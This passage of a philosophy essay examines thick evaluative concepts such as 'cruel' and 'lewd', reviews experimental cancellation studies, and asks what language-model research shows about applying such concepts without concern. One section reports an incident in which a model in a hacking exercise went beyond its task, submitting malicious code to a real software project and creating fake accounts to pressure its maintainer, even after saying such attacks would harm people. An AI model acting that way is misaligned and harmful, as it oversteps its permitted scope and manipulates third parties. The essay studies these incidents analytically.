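Kirchin disagrees with Väyrynen about what counts as an evaluation. Väyrynen takes an evaluation to be positive or negative, so he asks whether a speaker can use "lewd" or "cruel" without conveying that something is good or bad. Kirchin thinks a concept can be evaluative without being positive or negative. If so, a speaker who takes back the suggestion that an act was bad hasn't shown that only a neutral description remains. The football fan, for example, still has to judge which tackles are brutal and which are merely clumsy.

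If Kirchin is right, the bully makes an evaluation whenever he decides that an act is cruel, even though he doesn't object to it. This would help explain how he gets new cases right. But it would also mean that evaluating something as cruel doesn't require objecting to cruelty, so a defender of McDowell couldn't use the need for evaluation to show that the bully will make mistakes.

Eklund has a different worry, that Väyrynen's argument about critics may prove too much. An admirer of Nietzsche might think that goodness and badness are themselves part of a corrupt ideology. She wouldn't say that giving to charity is good or that it isn't, and she wouldn't ask whether it might be. If the critic's silence about "lewd" shows that the word isn't evaluative in meaning, the Nietzschean's silence should show the same about "good", which hardly anyone would accept. Väyrynen could reply that the Nietzschean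 is confused in a way that the critic of "lewd" isn't, but he would need an argument for treating them differently.

Eklund also points out that Väyrynen and McDowell could both be right. Perhaps, as McDowell thought, only people with a certain outlook can pick out lewdness for themselves. Others could still use the word "lewd" properly by relying on them, just as someone who overhears a conversation about Bob can ask where Bob lives without being able to recognise him. On Väyrynen's view, such an outsider would know what "lewd" means, but they might not be able to say whether the neighbour's remark at the funeral was lewd.

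### What do ordinary speakers find contradictory?

Philosophers in this dispute have mostly relied on their own sense of which sentences sound contradictory, but several researchers have now asked other people to judge. In the usual experiment, called a cancellation test, participants read a sentence in which a speaker, for instance, calls somebody rude and adds that she doesn't mean anything negative by it. They then rate how far she contradicts herself. If the evaluation is only an implicature, she should be able to take it back without contradicting herself.

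*Moral Language and Moore's Paradox* (Bauer, 2026) summarises a related experiment with 1,200 participants, which the philosophers Pascale Willemsen and Lucien Baumgartner presented in June 2026. G. E. Moore had observed that "It's raining but I don't think it's raining" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true. Willemsen and Baumgartner asked whether sentences like "Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it" sound absurd in the same way. They tested thick and thin words, both positive and negative, in sentences about the speaker and about other people. Participants largely accepted that someone could call an act wrong without disapproving of it.

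That result makes the second bully more plausible, since it suggests that ordinary speakers can make sense of a person who makes the same judgments as others but doesn't share their attitude. But *Moral and Moorean Incoherencies* reports experimental evidence of a connection between moral language and speakers' practical attitudes. The two results are compatible if listeners normally assume that a speaker disapproves but accept that he doesn't when he says so.

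The newest published cancellation study, *Thickness is more than affective valence* (2026), compares thick words in English, Dutch and Italian with descriptive words that people find equally pleasant or unpleasant. It combines cancellation with fill-in-the-blank tests and word-association data. Thick words behaved differently from the matched descriptive words, so their effects can't be due only to how pleasant or unpleasant people find them. Positive and negative thick words did not differ reliably.

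However, associations seem to influence the ratings. *An experimental and computational study of thick terms* (2022) reports that a word's pleasantness, together with the words that usually occur near it, predicts how easily people can cancel the evaluation. A participant may therefore find "cruel, but nothing negative" odd partly because she has so often seen "cruel" near unpleasant words. This makes it harder to treat the ratings as a direct measure of meaning.

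Earlier English experiments had found a clear difference between positive and negative words. Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, gave each of 700 participants one sentence in which a speaker used a word such as "honest" or "rude" and insisted that she meant it "in a fully neutral way". On a scale from 1 (definitely no contradiction) to 9 (definitely a contradiction), sentences with positive thick words averaged 4.90, close to the midpoint of 5, while those with negative thick words were clearly above it.

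For positive words, the most common answers were 1 and 9, so the average hides a split. Willemsen and colleagues suggest that positive words have two uses. Calling a man honest can be praise, or it can mean only that he did what anyone should, as when a shopkeeper gives the right change. We have no such minimum expectation for cruelty. In a second experiment, with 340 participants in the analysis, they rated negative behaviour as further from what they expected of others (1.66 points from the midpoint, on average) than positive behaviour (0.91 points). In a third, participants took a positive word to express little or no praise if the person it described had only met expectations.

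The first experiment in this series was Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*. Of 868 participants, 89 failed a training round about contradictions, which left 779. Each read sentences of one type only and rated them on the same scale:

| What the speaker says and then takes back | Example | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Something the word's meaning entails | It's a couch, but not a piece of furniture | 7.33 |
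| Negative evaluation of behaviour | What she did was rude, but nothing negative | 7.29 |
| Negative evaluation of character | She is rude, but nothing negative | 7.21 |
| Positive evaluation of character | She is friendly, but nothing positive | 6.22 |
| Positive evaluation of behaviour | What she did was friendly, but nothing positive | 5.98 |
| A suggestion common to most contexts | She ate some of the cookies, and perhaps all | 3.04 |
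| A suggestion that depends on the context | The chocolate is good value, but we needn't buy it | 2.70 |

The examples are shortened. In the full sentences, the speaker says "by that I am not saying" before she takes something back. That wording leaves open whether she denies it or only declines to assert it.

Thick words were much closer to entailments than to implicatures, which counts against the claim that the evaluation is an ordinary implicature. "Cruel", applied to behaviour, scored 8.05, almost the same as the entailment for "couch" (8.07) and well above one about a lake (6.10). "Honest" scored only 5.12. Overall, positive and negative thick words were still slightly easier to cancel than entailments. Willemsen and Reuter thought the results favoured, but did not fully confirm, the view that the evaluation is part of the meaning.

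The philosopher Bianca Cepollaro, commenting on Willemsen in *Metaethics and Experimental Philosophy*, notes that both sides can explain such results. Those who think the evaluation is part of the word's meaning can say that participants charitably read some of the contradictory sentences non-literally. Those who think it comes from how the word is used can say that people associate the evaluation with the word so routinely that it is hard to remove.

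Another result bears more directly on whether thick words guide action. Willemsen and Judith Martens asked participants about a speaker who calls Jim's behaviour cruel and adds that she isn't saying he should have acted differently. The ratings were below the midpoint for every thick word they tested, and even lower than those for implicatures. Yet in another of their experiments, participants thought that a person making a decision would count such a word strongly for or against an option. People seem to treat cruelty as a reason against an act without assuming that anyone who mentions it is giving advice.

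None of these experiments tested whether a person who rejects an evaluation can identify the cases the word applies to. Participants judged what a speaker could say without contradicting herself, but didn't sort new acts into cruel and not cruel. If "cruel" entails "bad", the bully contradicts himself when he says that hiding the glasses was cruel but not bad, yet he may still be right that it was cruel. And if the evaluation is only an implicature, an outsider might know the meaning of "cruel" and still be unable to apply it without thinking about why people object to cruelty.

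The participants probably shared the evaluation in most of the words, since few people reject the evaluation in "cruel" or "honest". Willemsen and Reuter deliberately left out sexual and religious words because many people object to the values behind them. A test of mastery would need those words and people who disagree about them. For example, researchers could ask believers in chastity, and people who grew up with the ideal but rejected it, to judge the couple who read erotic novels aloud and the widow who remarries within the month. They would also have to ask both groups for their reasons, since someone who has rejected the ideal might give the right verdict by remembering what the nuns would have said.

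## What do language models show about applying thick concepts without concern?

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns to use words from an enormous amount of human writing. If someone describes the neighbour's remark to the widow and asks whether it was lewd, the model will give a verdict and usually a sensible reason for it. It looks like a real example of the outsider philosophers have had to imagine, though nobody has settled whether a model cares about anything.

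### Bread for a patient who can't eat gluten

Graff (2024), in *Moral Sensitivity and the Limits of Artificial Moral Agents*, asks whether a machine could reliably do the right thing, leaving aside whether it would deserve credit. He takes from McDowell, Martha Nussbaum and others the idea that acting well requires moral sensitivity, the practical skill of recognising which features of a situation matter morally, and how. If this skill can't be codified, as McDowell thought, a machine that follows a fixed list of rules won't have it. Suppose a care robot reminds an old man to take his medicine and he refuses. Whether it should tell his family depends on how clearly he is thinking and how overbearing they are. A rule that mentions families who are "appropriately concerned" only postpones the problem, because the robot then needs rules for recognising appropriate concern.

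Machines that learn from examples, as language models do, avoid this difficulty but run into the one about the number series, because any set of examples fits many rules. Graff thinks people settle on the same rule because they share what Wittgenstein called a form of life, which Graff traces partly to biology and partly to upbringing. When a child pulls the cat's tail, her father asks how she would like it, and she hears the tone of his voice. Graff says a machine in training gets only a number or a label such as "wrong".

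Graff's example is a robot that learns to stop a patient who can't eat gluten from ordering bread. Its designers want it to prevent harm, but it may have learned to block orders of anything shaped like bread. When the shop starts selling gluten-free loaves, the robot stops the patient from buying those too. Graff points out that image classifiers make equally strange mistakes. One may correctly label a picture as a panda, then label it as a gibbon after a change too slight to matter to a person.

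Graff accepts that a machine might in principle do the right thing at least as often as a good person, but he objects that we couldn't know this in advance. We judge people partly by the reasons they give and how they take correction, and he thinks these signs mean little in a machine that doesn't share our form of life. So even if the machine had succeeded so far, we would have no good grounds for trusting it with the next case. This claim is weaker than the second premise of the disentangling argument, that the outsider will fail.

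Graff makes an exception for some public decisions. After a disaster, a hospital may have more casualties than it can treat, and most countries already use checklists or decision trees to decide who comes first, partly because people don't want these decisions to depend on a particular nurse's moral intuitions. A machine that follows rules might do well enough here. But Graff would not extend the exception to public decisions that call for discretion. Between 2004 and 2019 the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because officials relied on checklists and algorithms and had too little freedom to look at individual cases. Most of the parents had made simple administrative errors. Officials had to distinguish these from malicious ones, and it is hard to write a checklist for what counts as malicious.

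### Can a machine take correction?

Graff's account of training fits language models poorly. The text they learn from contains explanations, reproaches, apologies and excuses as well as verdicts. Graff says we can't ask a machine that goes wrong to imagine the situation from another person's point of view, but anyone can ask a chatbot to do that and get a relevant answer. A chatbot can also explain that gluten-free bread is safe for the patient because the point was to protect him from gluten.

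Graff could object that "I see your point" is a sign of understanding only in someone who shares our form of life, since a program trained on human writing would produce the sentence whether or not it understood. He would be right that a single reply is weak evidence. But he also allows that moral competence might consist of information-processing capacities, without any further understanding. If so, we can test a model for those capacities by changing the details of a case and checking whether its answers change as they should.

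He also argues that it is hard to put a moral situation into training data. A classifier can be given all of an image, whereas what someone owes a friend may depend on tones of voice and years of shared memories. This is a serious problem for a household robot. It matters less for the question about outsiders, because McDowell's outsider is supposed to fail even with a full description of the case.

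Many people would doubt machines for the simpler reason that they don't feel anything. Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that an agent could act intentionally, possess moral concepts, and understand and respond to moral reasons without being conscious, that is, without there being anything it is like to be that agent. Semler is responding to philosophers who think moral agency requires consciousness. Graff sets a different condition, a form of life, but shared feeling is a large part of it, so Semler's argument is relevant to his view too.

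Raffaele Rodogno compared the concept of wrongness with the concept of red. A blind woman with a device that identifies colours could draw most of the inferences about red that other people draw, but Rodogno thought she would miss some, such as those connecting colours with moods. Semler replies that she can learn that blue calms people, and might even work out that red suggests anger because it is the colour of fire and blood. It would be odd to say she had no concept of red. Similarly, an agent that had never felt pain could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do.

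Semler borrows Alison Hills's list of the abilities that make up moral understanding, which include following someone's explanation of why an act is wrong, giving the explanation in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. These abilities are close to what we ordinarily mean by mastery of a word, and none of them obviously requires feeling. But a person who had never felt pain might still misjudge a case like a shoe that rubs the heel. Semler accepts that it may be an open empirical question whether anyone can design a system that lacks consciousness but uses moral concepts correctly.

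Carissa Véliz has objected that an agent needs some experience of pleasure and pain to be morally competent. Semler answers that we understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer even though we can't imagine what its suffering is like. But the people who understand this have all felt pain themselves, and Semler admits that the case for an agent with no experience at all is partly speculative.

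Semler also argues that an agent without consciousness could want other people to do well, since a desire needn't feel like anything. If that is right, a model without feelings might still have some concern for others, so even one that applied "cruel" perfectly would not necessarily be an example of mastery without concern. Semler doesn't say that any existing system has such desires, or even that existing systems have concepts.

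### Is Eric polite?

In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, a large set of moral test questions for language models. In the part on virtue, the model reads a short description of what someone did and has to say which of five trait words fits. In one item, Eric sees a man running towards a lift and holds the door with his foot. In a companion item, he presses the button to close it. The five words include "polite" and "rude". The model gets credit for a description only if it is right about all five words, so guessing succeeds about 8% of the time.

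The best model in 2021 got 64% of the ordinary descriptions right and 38% of a set chosen to be harder. GPT-3, a much larger model that was shown only a few examples, got 18% and just under 10%. These scores are now only of historical interest.

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, used the same questions to study what goes on inside six more recent models. As a model processes a sentence, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Xu and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the correct answer from these. If *h* is the list of activations, the probe's estimate that the answer is yes is

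P(yes) = σ(w · h + b),

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. In Llama-3.3-70B, a model made by Meta, probes reached 95% accuracy on the virtue questions, compared with 84% on questions about which outcome is better.

The 95% and the 64% from 2021 measure different things. The 95% is a probe's accuracy, not that of the model's own answers, and it seems to count each answer separately. If a probe had a 95% chance of being right about each word and its errors were independent, it would be right about all five only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. And if only one word in five fits, a probe that always answered no would be 80% accurate.

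Later checks by Xu and colleagues weaken the result further. When they reworded the descriptions without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions often changed. Someone who knows what "polite" means would give the same answer under either wording. When they altered the activations along the directions the probes had found, the model changed its preference for option A or option B, but its ethical accuracy did not improve. These failures may lie in the probes rather than the model, so the 95% is weak evidence either way about whether Llama has mastered the words.

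Even a perfect score on questions like the one about Eric and the lift would show little more than an ability to sort familiar cases. The questions have also been public for years, so later models may have been trained on the answers. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing tests for relying on ready-made scenarios in which the morally relevant features already stand out. The writer of the item about Eric had already picked out the running man and the door. In real life, Eric would also have a phone in his hand and a meeting to get to, and he might not notice the man.

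### Are there separate directions for loyalty and care?

One could pass a test like this with a single scale from good to bad and some knowledge of what each word is usually about. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for something more specific, using five categories from moral psychology (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity). They studied 14 models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Seven were base models, which have only learned to predict text, and the other seven were versions of the same models trained further to follow instructions.

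For each category they collected about 200 short scenarios. To find a direction for loyalty, they averaged the activations for the loyalty scenarios and subtracted the average for scenarios of other kinds:

v = average(loyalty) − average(others).

They then gave the models Reddit posts that people had labelled by category, and measured how far each post's activations pointed along *v*. If a model treats loyalty as a category of its own, posts about loyalty should score higher.

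Labelled posts tended to score higher than comparison items for all five categories in all seven base models. The effects were often small, with gaps between the two sets of scores ranging from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. In every case, a labelled post outscored a comparison item more than 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Authority had the strongest typical effect and loyalty the weakest.

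Further training changed these directions but did not create them. It made care more distinct in one Llama model and made all five categories less distinct in one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Yu and colleagues also added or subtracted multiples of each direction while a model was answering a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and category, the answers changed almost linearly with the amount added. So these directions affect the models' answers, which Xu and colleagues could not show for theirs.

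This is good evidence that a program can learn several moral categories from text alone, before anyone trains it to behave well. It also counts against the suspicion that models have only a crude sense of good and bad. But the categories are much broader than thick concepts. "Care" covers both kindness and cruelty, and a model could tell posts about loyalty from posts about fairness without being able to tell a disloyal friend from one who had a good reason to leave. In one Llama model, the features connected with care did divide more finely, into those for physical suffering and those for emotional distress. Nobody has yet shown a comparable division between the neighbour's remark and the schoolmaster's.

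### Bad deeds and bad grammar

Someone indifferent to morality should have no trouble judging grammar. "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" is grammatical, whatever one thinks of the speaker. The model Qwen2.5-7B rated its grammar −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10, but gave 9.29 for grammar to a sentence about spending one's retirement savings on clean water for villages in a drought.

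These ratings come from *Value Entanglement*, in which Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models confuse moral value with other kinds of value. They wrote 17 sentences describing acts that ranged from very good to very bad, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical mistakes. In another set, they added an irrelevant object to each sentence, such as a cheap or an expensive watch, and asked the models about economic value. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

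Many models did not keep moral value, grammar and economic value apart. The table shows how closely some models' ratings followed the quality they were meant to measure, and how closely their ratings of grammar and economic value followed human moral ratings.

| Model | Moral ratings and human moral ratings | Grammar ratings and human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings and human moral ratings | Economic ratings and real prices | Economic ratings and human moral ratings |
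|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

The confusion runs in one direction, since the moral ratings in the table are very close to human ones and hardly respond to grammar or price. Cho and colleagues did not find the confusion in the answers of large closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, so it isn't an inevitable result of learning from text. Base models showed it in their activations too, so it can arise without later training towards approved answers. The researchers suspect that it arises partly because the word "good" has many uses.

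They also intervened in Qwen2.5-7B by reversing the part of its activations that lay along a moral direction. The correlation between its economic ratings and real prices then rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, which suggests that moral information had been interfering with the ratings. It isn't clear exactly how the intervention works, since a reversal might be expected to make good deeds lower the ratings instead of removing their influence.

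The outsider philosophers imagine can describe things accurately but misses the evaluation. These models have nearly the opposite fault, since the evaluation affects descriptions it has nothing to do with. They are therefore poor examples of someone who sees only the neutral facts, but this fault doesn't show that they care. Words for terrible acts also tend to appear near other unpleasant words, and a program that learns from such associations could give the sentence about the children a lower score without caring what happened to them.

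### Right answers and competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini et al., 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model that calls teasing cruel only because the two words often occur together performs well when the teasing is cruel, but gets it wrong when two old friends enjoy teasing each other.

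The main difficulty is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without engaging in it, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. They recommend tests designed to expose imitation as well as tests designed to confirm competence. For the child who wants chocolate, one could change the history of the red cup, which should affect the verdict, and then change the cup from red to green, which shouldn't. A model that responded correctly to hundreds of such changes would be hard to dismiss as a mimic.

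Researchers rarely test this way. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers in *Beyond Verdicts* and found that the tests put too much weight on correct verdicts and too little on the quality of the reasoning. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where someone who co-wrote the roadmap works, illustrates why this matters in practice with the example of relying on a model to allocate organs for transplant. That case is close to Graff's exception for disaster triage, but officials can't read a language model's rules in advance to see what it will do, as they can with a checklist.

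Competence in this sense still doesn't require concern. Daniel, who stayed at the party while Ruth cried outside, might judge everyone's kindness for the right reasons. The Martian is a harder case because it reaches its verdicts by predicting the islanders' reactions, but an examiner who saw only its answers might not be able to tell that it did.

### The attack on a software maintainer

We can sometimes compare what a model calls harmful with what it does. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran a hacking exercise in which models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the exercise had internet access and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the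 exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

The institute then replayed the situation in simulations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results for models from other companies.

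This looks like the bully who correctly calls an act cruel and does it anyway. That would be a case of correct judgment without the motivation McDowell thought must come with a full view of the situation. But Järviniemi and colleagues also found that the model's written reasoning during an attack frequently included the poorly grounded conclusion that the people it was targeting were simulated. A bully who told himself that his victim was only an actor would be closer to McDowell's weak-willed person, whose desire clouds his view. However, the written reasoning may not have produced the attack, so we can't be sure that either description fits.

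### Is a language model an outsider?

McDowell's outsider has only a notebook of verdicts to go on. A language model has been trained on the equivalent of the villagers' letters, sermons, divorce petitions and novels, in which they explain at length what they object to and why. If the model judges the remark at the funeral tea correctly, it may have used those explanations, so its success doesn't refute McDowell, just as the success of the woman who left the convent school doesn't.

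After most models have learned from text, developers also train them by rewarding answers that people approve of and discouraging the rest, which is a little like an upbringing. So if a model uses "cruel" well, we can't easily tell whether it learned to do so from descriptions alone or from being corrected by people who dislike cruelty. Studying base models, which haven't had this later training, removes this complication, and work by Yu and colleagues suggests that they already distinguish moral categories. But base models have still learned from the letters and sermons in their training text.

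It is also unclear what would count as a model caring or failing to care. With Daniel, we assume that the same man judges Ruth's situation and stays in his chair, and that his feelings about her on Saturday are related to his feelings on Sunday. With a model, we might look at its answers about its values, a direction in its activations, or its behavior during a long task, and these can be inconsistent with each other. The direction that shifts its answers to a questionnaire may have no effect on whether it attacks a stranger's software. Mythos 5 said when asked that an attack would harm real people, but it attacked anyway during the exercise, and there may have been no single state present both times. To test McDowell's claim about virtue, we would need to know that the model had the same view of the situation when it attacked as when it answered the question.

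A language model most resembles someone who knows a great deal about what others value, and perhaps someone who can imagine valuing it. It is nothing like the visitor who takes "chaste" for a neutral label. None of these studies shows whether a model endorses anything.

A cleaner experiment would use a network that had not read the explanations. In 2006 Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network on the verdicts of 60 college students about a set of moral examples, and Graff reports that it extended them to new examples with some accuracy. Researchers could do the same with "lewd" by training a much larger network on neutral descriptions of thousands of acts, each with the villagers' verdict but no reasons, sermons or novels. They could then test it on the neighbour, the doctor and the schoolmaster. Writing the descriptions would be hard, since even "his hand lingers" hints at what is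 wrong. But if the network succeeded, researchers could examine its activations, which they can't do with a visitor's mind. They might find a direction that tracked whether someone was treating another person's grief as an opportunity. The network would then have learned something very like the villagers' evaluative point from their verdicts alone.
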